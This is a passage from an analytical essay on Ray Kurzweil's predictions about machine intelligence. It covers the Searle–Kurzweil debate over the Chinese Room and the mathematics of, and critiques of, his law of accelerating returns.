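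He was much less definite about general intelligence. In the section on people's concept of themselves, he described increasingly demanding tasks. One was for a computer to read a book, magazine or newspaper, update its knowledge, and write a synopsis or critique. He thought this would probably happen in the first half of the twenty-first century. He judged passing the Turing test to be about as difficult, because it requires mastery of written language and wide knowledge of the world. He thought watching a moving scene and understanding it would be at least as hard.

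The chronology at the back of the book gives a wider range for the Turing test, between 2020 and 2070. The wide range was reasonable because nobody had a scale for understanding a newspaper comparable to chess ratings, where Kurzweil only needed to extend a line through decades of data. For the early 2000s, the chronology predicts telephones that translate between languages and computers that drive cars with the help of sensors in the road.

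In 1990 Kurzweil was writing about what machines could do and when they might do more. He did not present any of this as a singularity, and he gave no special place to the moment when machines would overtake people. The word "singularity" does not appear in the titles of his chapters or of the invited articles. Neither Vinge nor Moravec is among the contributors, though Vinge's column had come out in 1983 and Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988.

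### Four dates in the next century

Kurzweil begins *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by predicting that people will no longer be the cleverest and most able beings on Earth by 2100. He immediately takes the statement back, because its truth "depends on how we define human".

The book has three parts. "Probing the Past" covers evolution, intelligence and consciousness, and "Preparing the Present" describes what computers could do in 1999 and how to build artificial brains and bodies. The last part, "To Face the Future", describes the world at four dates, as though each were the present.

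| Year | Computing for $1,000 | Machines and daily life | Human beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About a trillion calculations per second | Translating telephones are common; most routine business takes place between a person and a virtual personality | A movement against the technology is growing |
| 2019 | Roughly one human brain | Displays in glasses and contact lenses provide virtual reality; people talk and gesture to computers | Some people have automated companions, teachers and lovers |
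| 2029 | About a thousand human brains | Computers have read all available literature; people debate their legal rights | Implants improve sight, hearing, memory and reasoning |
| 2099 | A single cent buys a billion times the capacity of all humans on Earth | Most conscious entities have no permanent physical presence | Humans who exist as software far outnumber those with only natural brains |

Kurzweil calculated that computers would match the brain's computing power in about 2019. He thought the most advanced computers of the late 1990s were about a million times simpler than a brain and that computer speed was doubling every year, so twenty doublings would close the gap. He allowed that the million might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred either way but, as in Moravec's forecasts, an error of that size moves the date by only a few years.

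The prices in the table do not follow that trend, though. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. Going from a trillion in 2009 to that figure in 2019 is a 20,000-fold gain, which would take a doubling about every eight and a half months. For the following decade he expected only a thousandfold gain, or one doubling a year. If progress keeps speeding up, the doubling time should shrink from one decade to the next.

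Kurzweil thought that the organization and content of a mind, which he called the software of intelligence, were as important as fast hardware, and he suggested two main ways to get them. Engineers could scan a human brain in detail and copy its circuits into a computer, or they could train a new system to read and then give it the world's books, magazines and journals. An appendix describes three basic methods for building such a system. Recursion breaks a problem into smaller versions of itself, as a chess program does when it looks at each move, each reply and each reply to that reply. A neural net adjusts the connections among many simple units until it recognizes a pattern. An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, and varies them to make the next generation.

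In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that machines would read with understanding sometime in the first half of the twenty-first century, but in 1999 he expected this in the century's second decade. He also wrote that it would become hard in that decade to distinguish clearly between human and machine abilities. This fits awkwardly with the book's later chapters, where the debate over what counts as human is still growing in 2029. The date people have remembered is 2029, for human-level machines, a forecast that the publisher of Kurzweil's 2024 book dates to his 1999 and 2005 books.

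Kurzweil supported the shorter dates with Kasparov's experience. In 1990 the chess champion was sure that no computer would come close to beating him, because those he had played were so weak. Seven years later one beat him. Kurzweil expected people to have the same experience with every other skill, one after another. The story is a good warning against judging a technology by its present state. But Kasparov could have seen the danger in 1990 from the ratings, and there were no ratings for the skills Kurzweil cared most about, such as humor and the ability to see ideas in context.

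He also argued that a computer with a human level of intelligence "will necessarily roar past it". Whereas Good expected such a machine to pull ahead by designing a better one, Kurzweil expected it to do so as soon as it reached the human level, because computers can already store billions of facts without error, search them in fractions of a second and pass what they have learned to other computers. He added that electronic circuits are at least a million times faster than neurons. A machine that combined these advantages with human understanding would surpass any person even if it never improved its own design. This part of his case is persuasive, but it depends on building a machine that has human understanding and keeps a computer's memory, and a copy of a brain's circuits might forget things as people do.

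After three chapters set ten years apart, Kurzweil jumps seventy years, from 2029 to 2099. He gives no chapter to the decades in which machines would far surpass people, which Vinge had said nobody could foresee. But he describes the end of the century in as much detail as its beginning, so he does not accept Vinge's limit on prediction for what comes after those decades.

### Merging with the machines

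Kurzweil expected people to become machines themselves, gradually and by choice, whereas Moravec's machines are the descendants of human beings, and most people retire. The change begins with medicine. Surgeons were already fitting deaf patients with cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve of hearing, and treating Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 similar devices would be improving healthy brains through direct connections that carry large amounts of information. At some point people would have their brains scanned and move into faster and more reliable hardware, much as Moravec's patient does. He expected nanotechnology to rebuild the body's organs cell by cell with stronger materials.

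By 2099, in this account, nobody can draw a clear line between humans and computers. Machine intelligences that developed from models of human minds claim to be human, and many people have no fixed body. Life expectancy no longer has any meaning, since people who exist as software can keep backup copies of themselves. A person could also appear in a new body at will.

*On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (Sawyer and Dewdney, 1999), a dialogue for the *Ottawa Citizen*, opened with a summary in which people willingly accept implants. This fairly describes Kurzweil's view of the early stages, but it is less convincing for the end of the century, when he expects humans without implants to be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who have them. A person who must choose between an implant and exclusion from most of society may accept the implant without wanting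 it. Vinge and Moravec had argued that competition would force companies and governments to adopt better machines, and here individuals face the same pressure.

Merging also allowed Kurzweil to avoid the conflict that worried Vinge, because machines would have nobody to displace if they and people became the same thing. Yet Kurzweil wrote in the prologue that machines would truly compete with the full range of human thought and have goals of their own. He reasoned that human values and emotions are goals that often conflict, and that any mind dealing with the world at a high level of abstraction needs such goals. He expected the machines' values to be partly human, because engineers would derive them from models of people, but "not necessarily the same". He gave no reason to expect the differences to be harmless before the merger was complete.

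### Machines that say they are conscious

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, "spiritual" roughly means "conscious". Kurzweil predicted that machines would appear to have personalities, emotions and free will, and that people would believe their reports of spiritual experiences. He predicted that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and most people would accept the claim.

This forecast, like the one in his later essay on identity, is about human opinion, so pollsters could check it without knowing whether any machine was conscious. Kurzweil asked his readers to imagine a computer that displays the message that it is lonely and bored and would like company. A single line of code could produce this message, so the words alone prove nothing. Kurzweil wrote that one should consider how the message came about before dismissing it. He thought people would find it much harder to dismiss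 if it arose from a process as complex as the one that makes a lonely person speak.

People who accept the machines' claims might still be wrong, because people attribute feelings even to very simple programs. Papert's article in the 1990 book is about one such program, ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Wide acceptance of the machines' claims would therefore show that the machines were convincing, which is what makers of companions and virtual personalities would want anyway.

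### Searle's review

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) reviewed the book in *Hello, HAL*, for the *New York Times*, together with two others on the same theme. He called it the best of the three and wrote that it gives readers "the most bits for your buck". The harshest review was John Searle's "I Married a Computer", in *The New York Review of Books* of April 1999.

For the sake of argument, Searle accepted everything Kurzweil had said about the growth of computing power and what computers would be able to do, but he argued that none of it had any bearing on consciousness.

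Searle's main argument was the Chinese Room, which he had first published in 1980. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out other shapes as instructed and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he still does not understand a word. A computer only follows such rules. Searle concluded that if following them does not give him an understanding of Chinese, it cannot give a computer one either.

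For the review, he adapted the argument to chess. A man who doesn't know the game receives symbols that stand for positions on a board. He follows a rule book, returns other symbols and wins. The people outside think he is a good player, but he has no idea that he is playing chess.

Searle thought Deep Blue was in the same position, and he explained how it chose a move. If each player always has eight possible moves, looking twelve moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining 8^12, or about 69 billion, final positions. At 200 million positions a second, this takes just under six minutes. The machine scores each final position on the pieces lost, the number of available moves and other factors, some 8,000 in total according to IBM. It then works back from these scores to the present position and picks the move with the highest result. Kasparov was looking at a board, making plans and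 probably remembering other games. Searle saw the match as a contest between Kasparov and a team of engineers, and he thought the machine's victory was no more a blow to human dignity than a pocket calculator's ability to do arithmetic.

Searle accused Kurzweil of two confusions. One is between simulating a thing and producing it. A perfect computer model of the stomach will not digest a pizza, and Searle saw no reason to expect a model of the brain to be conscious. Using neural nets does not change this, because an ordinary computer can carry out any calculation a neural net can.

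The other confusion is between features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks and those that exist only because people treat something in a certain way. A banknote has its chemical composition independently of any observer, but it is money only because people use it as money. Searle put the intelligence of a calculator in the same class as the money. A person who adds two and two is really doing arithmetic, whereas a calculator is a circuit with changing voltages that people have designed so that they can read the voltages as numbers.

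Searle also pointed out that Kurzweil had misstated the Church-Turing thesis, a basic principle of computer science. Kurzweil took it to mean that every problem a human being can solve reduces to a set of algorithms. The thesis is actually that a very simple kind of computer can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution. Kurzweil needed to show that everything people do has an algorithmic solution, which does not follow from the thesis.

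### Kurzweil's reply

In May The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil with a reply from Searle. Kurzweil complained that Searle had attacked a caricature. He said he had never claimed that computing power was enough. His main thesis was that scientists would learn how to organize it by studying the brain in microscopic detail, and he said Searle had hardly mentioned this. He also said he had brought up Deep Blue to contrast its method with human thinking. Searle replied by quoting the next page of the book, where Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was really thinking and that Kasparov had not had time to think very much. Both men quoted correctly, because Kurzweil had contrasted the two methods and called both thinking, which his definition of intelligence allows and Searle's does not.

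Kurzweil answered the Chinese Room argument by saying that the man is only a small part of the system, like the central processor of a computer. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which also includes the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also pointed out that the man would need millions of years to do the work. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain gives a similar figure, since a person carrying out one instruction a second would need about three million years to do what a brain does in one second.

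Moravec wrote to the magazine in Kurzweil's support. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999), he called the Chinese Room "hoary" and saw the dispute as reflecting a gulf between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the new sciences of the mind.

Searle answered that the speed was irrelevant. He argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese because he can't get from the shapes of the symbols to their meanings, and that if he can't, neither can the whole system. This last step doesn't follow, because a whole often has abilities that its parts lack, as Kurzweil's remark about neurons shows. In 1980 Searle had offered a better reply, in which the man memorizes the rules and does all the work in his head. He is then the entire system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the machine can say that his brain now supports two minds,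 one of which understands Chinese without the other knowing. That sounds strange, but so does memorizing billions of pages of rules, and intuitions about such a case are weak evidence.

Kurzweil also objected that something that doesn't truly understand a language will soon give itself away to a competent questioner. This assumes that good answers require understanding, which Searle denied. The charge that Searle's argument was circular was also wrong, because he started with a man who knows no Chinese and did not infer the man's lack of understanding from the premise that he was a computer.

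Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. He wrote that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain, not a simulation or a duplicate. Searle asked which function Kurzweil meant. Searle said his own calculator is equivalent to him in producing answers but doesn't have the conscious thoughts he has while producing them.

The stomach example supports Searle more than Kurzweil, since an artificial stomach has to contain real acid and enzymes or something else that breaks down food. But it's not obvious that a mind resembles digestion. A simulated storm produces no rain, whereas a simulated addition produces the actual sum, because addition is a process on information and any device that carries it out has added. A good enough model of the brain will be conscious if consciousness is like addition, but will lack something the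 brain has if consciousness is like digestion. Neither Searle nor Kurzweil gave an independent reason to think it is like one rather than the other, and their exchange goes no further.

Searle and Kurzweil disagreed less than their tone suggests. Searle had no objection in principle to a conscious artificial brain, which might have a different chemistry, as long as it had the same power to cause consciousness as a natural one. Kurzweil insisted that he wanted to re-create the brain's causal powers. Searle noticed that this concedes part of the book's argument. Kurzweil had written that people would become "software, not hardware", but software has no causal powers until a particular machine runs it. If the kind of machine matters, a person cannot simply move to any convenient one.

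### What the dispute leaves open

A machine could transform society without being conscious. Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it was thinking, and a computer that designs better computers, takes over jobs or guides weapons would have the same effects either way. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can do a designer's work, and Vinge's argument about competition requires machines that give their owners an advantage. Searle had already granted Kurzweil everything these arguments use, since neither requires machines to understand anything in Searle's sense.

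Searle's complaint that Kurzweil says almost nothing about how the brain works is more relevant to the forecasts. Kurzweil's best answer to the charge that he relied on Moore's law was that scientists would copy the brain's methods, but Searle thought brain science was still in its infancy. If Searle was right, building human-level machines by copying the brain would take longer than Kurzweil expected, though engineers could still build them by training a new kind of system on the world's books.

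Kurzweil's promise that people could escape death by merging with computers depends much more on consciousness than his predictions do. Suppose all his forecasts for 2099 come true and most people have moved into computers, but Searle is right that running a program isn't enough to produce consciousness. Like the patient with chips in his brain in Searle's story, the software people would still say they felt fine, but they would experience nothing, so the merger would have killed people instead of saving them from death.

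Searle also asked questions that remain even if the copies are conscious. If someone makes a million copies of himself, who gets to vote, who owns the house, and who is his spouse married to? Kurzweil replied that he had discussed such legal issues.

### From a survey to a theory of history

The 1999 book attracted far more publicity than the 1990 one. *Kurzweil's law* credits the best-seller with reviving a long-neglected debate about machine intelligence. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was so alarmed by it that he called for limits on research. In 1999 Kurzweil won the National Medal of Technology, which President Clinton presented to him at the White House.

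Kurzweil still did not call his subject the singularity. None of the chapter titles or summaries contains the word, but it occurs in the back matter. The reading list there includes Vinge's paper, with his name misspelled "Vigne", and a page of web links includes an article on Vinge's view of the Singularity, which Kurzweil listed under consciousness and spirituality. Two admirers, Michael Beight and Steven Reddell, added the lines about the "Event Horizon of the Singularity" that open an electronic copy of the book circulating online. Kurzweil did use the image of a black hole, as Vinge had in *Omni*. Vinge used it to mean that nobody can see what lies ahead. Kurzweil, who thought he could see ahead quite well, compared falling into a black hole to living at a time when change becomes extremely fast.

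He based that confidence on a theory with no counterpart in the 1990 book, although a three-page section there treats evolution as an intelligent process. In the later book he begins with the Big Bang and argues that the pace of important events follows a general law. The universe went through three major changes in its first billionth of a second but later took billions of years for one, so its pace has slowed. Evolution has sped up. It took billions of years to produce the first cells and hundreds of millions for later advances, and human technology has continued the process at a rising speed. Kurzweil called the part of this theory about evolution and technology the law of accelerating returns.

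The theory changed how he made forecasts. In 1990 he predicted the chess result from chess ratings, and an error there would not have affected his forecast for the Turing test, which he gave as a fifty-year range. In 1999 nearly all his forecasts depended on one curve, so if it was wrong, most of them would be wrong together. He wrote that when chips reached their physical limits around 2020, some other technology would take over "without missing a beat", because a successor had always appeared before. The theory also led him to expect more change in the first two decades of the new century than in the whole of the twentieth, and gave him a reason to name years where he had once given ranges.

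## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil stated the law that as order grows exponentially, time speeds up exponentially. He meant that the gaps between important events keep getting shorter. In a passage reproduced in the online collection *Law of Accelerating Returns*, he also claimed that the law predicts the emergence of technology. He published a fuller statement of the law, with equations, two years later.

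### Four premises

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out an argument that comes down to four premises:

- Each stage of an evolutionary process produces the methods for the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially.
- A particular technology improves exponentially until it nears its limits, and then a different technology takes over.
- As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially.
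- Biological evolution and technology are both processes of this kind, and technology continues what biology began.

Computer design illustrates the feedback between stages. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers to work out much of the next design. This shows that better tools help, but not that they help enough to keep progress exponential, because the remaining problems may get harder at the same time, as they may in Good's intelligence explosion.

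In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) defined order as information that fits a purpose. The purpose is survival for a species and profit for a program that trades shares. A recording of radiation from space contains information, but doubling the recording's length doesn't produce a deeper order. The definition is sensible, but it has no unit, so nobody can check whether order has grown exponentially over the history of life. People can instead check the "returns" of the process, such as the speed or price of computers.

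The biological part of the argument is weaker. The steps that Kurzweil listed, from the first cells to *Homo sapiens*, come faster and faster, but they all lie on the one line of descent that led to humans. A similar history of bacteria would probably show no acceleration, though bacteria have been evolving for just as long.

Kurzweil also considered the usual objection that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new country and eat all the food. He replied that evolution draws on its own growing order and on the variety of its surroundings, both of which he called "relatively unbounded." He accepted that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but expected nobody to come near the limit for a century or more.

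### Five computing technologies

Computers are Kurzweil's main example of one technology replacing another. He argued that Moore's law describes only the fifth technology in a series that began with the American census of 1890.

| Technology | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines that counted the 1890 census |
| Relays | The British codebreaking machine Robinson |
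| Vacuum tubes | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS |
| Transistors | Computers in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

(He credited Robinson to Turing and wrote that it broke the Enigma code, but other engineers built it to attack a different German cipher.)

Each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, and finally levels off. When growth levels off, investors look for a replacement, which usually already works in some small market. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors were already common in portable radios, and they replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. In 2001, however,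 nanotube circuits worked only in laboratories and had not yet reached the small market that his account implies.

The idea that technologies overlap in this way predates Kurzweil. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) describes a 1975 study by Meyer and Vallee, who found that progress in power, speed and manufacturing was faster than exponential and consisted of smaller S-curves for individual technologies. They expected this growth to end through either gentle regulation or a catastrophe.

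Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from the whole twentieth century. Moravec had already drawn this kind of curve back through mechanical calculators, and he had also found that the doubling time was getting shorter. Kurzweil's addition was to treat the shortening as a law and extend it. On his graph, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line, the points curved upward. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He fitted this formula:

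S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. It gives a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Extended forward, it gives $1,000 the power of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in 2049. In 2005 Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^16 cps and kept the same dates. That was reasonable, since halving the target moves the date by less than a year.

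In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus described similar data differently, finding a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War and fast improvement only after it. A slow line followed by a fast one can look like a smooth upward curve, but the two patterns lead to different forecasts. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, Kurzweil's formula would give the computing capacity of one human brain for $1,000 in 2026, three years later than he expected, and that of all human brains in 2066, seventeen years later. The assumption that doubling times keep shrinking therefore matters more in longer-range forecasts.

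### From feedback to double exponential growth

Kurzweil's equations use three quantities that change with time t. V is the power of computers, measured in calculations per second for a fixed price. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is how much people spend on computing. The numbers c₁ to c₄ are constants.

He first assumes that the power of computers is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

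V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Putting V into the second equation gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is the rule for exponential growth, and V follows it too:

W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the amount of knowledge at the start.

This is an ordinary Moore's law with a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds spending that grows exponentially by itself, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and assumes that knowledge now grows in proportion to both spending and computer power:

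dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W.

Dividing by W and integrating gives

ln W = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t) + a constant.

The logarithm of W grows exponentially, so W itself grows double exponentially.

The 2001 essay contains a mistake here. Its formula for V simplifies to one whose exponent grows with the square of time. This growth is faster than exponential but not double exponential, as Kurzweil called it and Sandberg repeated. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has the correct solution.

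A more serious problem is that the equations conflict with Kurzweil's own numbers. Dividing dW/dt by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge equals c₁c₂N, so it should rise in direct proportion to spending. The doubling time fell from three years in the early twentieth century to one year at the end, so the growth rate tripled, and spending on computing should have tripled too. The appendix puts spending in 2005 at about a trillion dollars a year, which implies that the world was spending about a third of a trillion a year on tabulators and adding machines before 1950. Real spending must have been far lower, so the model, though right in its general shape, greatly exaggerates how much extra spending speeds up progress.

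### Does any version become infinite?

None of the equations Kurzweil adopted has a mathematical singularity, and he wrote that growth rates would remain finite though "extraordinarily large."

Kurzweil's third premise is that people spend more on computing because it has become more effective. In his equations, however, spending rises at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge. Sandberg saw no clear reason for this and noted that any feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a singularity at a finite date. Kurzweil's verbal argument includes such feedback, so it implies a singularity that his equations do not produce.

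Very little feedback is enough. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), starting from x = 1,

and found x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. When n is very large, the exponent is barely above 1 and the singularity is far away, but it never disappears. Suppose spending rises only with the tenth root of knowledge, so that n = 10, and knowledge at first doubles every year. The curve becomes infinite after 14.4 years.

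Four years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) had tried the more optimistic assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer power, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their power, V = −1/t, which becomes infinite as t rises from negative values to 0. Moravec thought the multiplication was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Kurzweil, by contrast, assumed that V is only proportional to W and called this conservative, because innovations multiply one another's effects. If he was right about that, a more realistic model would have the singularity he wanted to avoid.

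In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil acknowledged that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity. He rejected such models because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data matched a double exponential. He proposed instead that knowledge benefits from a network effect. Doubling the size of the Internet makes it more useful to each user, he argued, but not twice as useful. If the value to each of n users is log n, the total value is n log n. Adding a term of this kind gives

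dW/dt = W + W ln W,

whose solution, starting from W = 1, is W = exp(e^t − 1). This is double exponential, and Moravec had derived it in 2003.

The argument from finite resources would also rule out a double exponential, which outgrows any finite supply of matter within a fairly short time. Sandberg pointed out that a model with a singularity can still be useful. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force becomes infinite when two point masses meet, but astronomers still use the theory to predict orbits. The singularity shows where the model stops applying. The data are a better reason for Kurzweil's choice, but quite different growth curves can fit a century of noisy prices.

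Without an infinite value, it is less clear why there should be a singularity at all. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially without ever producing a wealth explosion for its owner. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied to a similar criticism from Kevin Kelly that his metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is finite but seeing further is difficult, rather than to infinity. He compared the growth of the early Internet from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, which only scientists noticed, with its growth from 10 million to 80 million a decade later, which changed everyday life. Both increases look the same on a logarithmic graph. This is a good answer, but it means that the date of the Singularity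 depends on how much change people consider transformative, which can't be determined from the curve alone.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known use of the law is his claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The claim doesn't involve the equations for computing power.

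If the rate is 1 in 2000, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade as though its final rate had applied throughout gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total, because the rate is lower earlier in each decade. Summing continuously gives (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. The difference matters little given the size of the claim, but it helps explain some other numbers in Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*.

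| Quantity | Kurzweil in 2005 | Decades at their final rate | Continuous sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the twentieth century | 20 years | 20 years | 14.4 years |
| Progress in the twenty-first century | 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |
| Time needed after 2000 for a century of progress | 25 years | 25 years | 30 years |
| Time needed after 2000 for 20 years of progress | 14 years | 10 years | 12.6 years |

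Three of his figures come from counting each decade at its final rate. The last fits neither method. He wrote that the world would make another twenty years of progress by 2014 and then do the same again in only seven years. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, continued the series and found that it soon became absurd. If each step took half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit in by 2028. Bess's objection is fair to Kurzweil's wording, but not to his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that assumption, the steps shrink more slowly, taking about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and there is no final date.

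The assumption has much less support than the computing curve. In Kurzweil's formula for computer prices, the growth rate doubles about every 57 years. If progress is measured by how many times computers double in power, that formula gives the twenty-first century about 196 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That is nearly twice what a constant rate would give, but about a hundredth of 20,000. The larger figure depends on a separate claim about the paradigm-shift rate, Kurzweil's term for how often fundamental methods change.

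### The milestone chart

According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted historical turning points that the physicist Theodore Modis had collected and concluded that this rate was doubling every decade. The chart of such events in *The Singularity Is Near* runs from the origin of life to the computer. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

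The line means that the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the event's age. Suppose one event happened four billion years ago, the next two billion years ago, the next one billion, and so on. After 32 halvings the series reaches last year, and infinitely many more events must happen before today. Read literally, the chart describes hyperbolic growth that becomes infinite at the moment someone draws it. Someone drawing it in 1900 would have found almost the same line, because a century does not visibly move events that are millions of years old.

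The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line toward the present, and Kelly cited the result in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid," arguing that a straight line can be extended only when time is on an ordinary scale and that the milestone charts show only acceleration. He was right about the mathematics, but his reply also means that these charts can't be the source of the ten-year doubling that the 20,000-year figure depends on.

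He referred Kelly to another chart in the book, which has an ordinary time axis and shows how long inventions took to come into wide use. The telephone, invented in 1876, took about 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans, while the World Wide Web, from 1991, took about seven. The adoption time therefore halved about every fifty years. From the personal computer to the Web, the halving time was about 13 years, much closer to Kurzweil's figure, but that comparison uses just two inventions. Adoption also measures how fast people buy things, and a free service that runs on computers they already own spreads faster than a telephone network that needs wires to every house.

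Many critics suspect that the choice of events produces the line. People know more about recent history and divide it more finely. They may count the spread of the first stone tools, which took hundreds of thousands of years, as one event but list the telephone, radio and television separately. Someone who picks a similar number of events from each tenfold span of time will get a straight line whatever happened.

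Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopedias and museums. This shows that he didn't invent a convenient selection, but it doesn't remove a bias that the compilers share, since they all looked back from the twentieth century. Modis, whose collection he used, also objected that the lists weren't independent. In notes to his own "canonical milestones," Modis explains that the dates are generally averages of clusters of events, which makes the points look more precise than they are. Modis's *The Singularity Myth* criticized Kurzweil more broadly for imprecise definitions, careless checking of data and missing error estimates.

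Similar doubts apply to the examples from technology. A LessWrong reviewer of *The Singularity Is Near* complained that Kurzweil seemed to have picked the technologies that fitted his law. Passenger aircraft, for instance, have hardly become faster since the 1960s. In 2001 he claimed that the law applies to all of technology but can be measured precisely in information technologies. If it holds only for these, it is still an important regularity, but gives much less reason to expect every part of life to change at the same speed.

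### Modis and the missing ceiling

Modis accepted that change had accelerated but thought it would soon slow down. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that apparent exponentials in nature are always the early part of an S-curve. The simplest such curve, the logistic, is

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains. When X has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is above it by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 percent of the ceiling the gap is about 15 percent, which Modis considered large enough for anyone to notice. Only about sevenfold growth then remains. He concluded that a technology already having serious effects on society could grow perhaps seven to fourteen times further, far too little for Kurzweil's Singularity.

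Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he expected new technologies to keep replacing old ones. Modis answered that a series of S-curves lies inside a larger S-curve, which eventually levels off. That may be true in the very long run, and Kurzweil himself allowed for a final limit, but they disagreed about how soon it would come.

The data can't decide this while growth is still at an early stage. Well before the midpoint, the logistic is almost identical to M e^(α(t − t₀)). A higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same curve, so many different ceilings fit equally well. Some of Modis's own examples show how easily a forecaster can choose one that is too low:

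- He used American oil production as a model S-curve approaching its ceiling. Output had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day by 2008, but new drilling methods then opened up shale deposits, and it rose to a record of about 13 million.
- In 2005 he found that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 percent of the population. More than nine in ten Americans now use it.
- In 2012 he expected Moore's law to allow less than eightfold further growth in the number of transistors on a processor. Intel's largest chip that year had about 3 billion, which would put the ceiling near 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022, has 80 billion.

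Shale oil is close to what Kurzweil described, since a new method started a new S-curve after the old one had leveled off. But American oil output had declined for decades before the new method took over. A replacement can arrive late, and even a twenty-year gap would ruin a forecast that depends on continuous growth.

Modis also tested the milestones directly in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his work from two decades earlier. He wrote that an exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The result counts against anyone who extends the milestone series as Drum did, though Kurzweil had already rejected such extensions. It also depends on judgment,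 since someone who considers the smartphone or deep learning as important as the older milestones could fill at least one of the gaps.

### Is the economy speeding up?

Economic data avoid some of these problems because nobody has to choose the important events. Sandberg reports that Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth, which matched the data better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Hanson's result is consistent with Kurzweil's claim that growth has become much faster over the long run, but it places the increase in two rare jumps. Within each period the growth rate hardly changed, so there is no continuous acceleration to extend into the next few decades.

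In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like if fast progress in computing were about to spread to everything else. He considered two ways this could happen. Consumers might spend a growing share of their money on information products, or companies might replace workers and other resources with computers and software.

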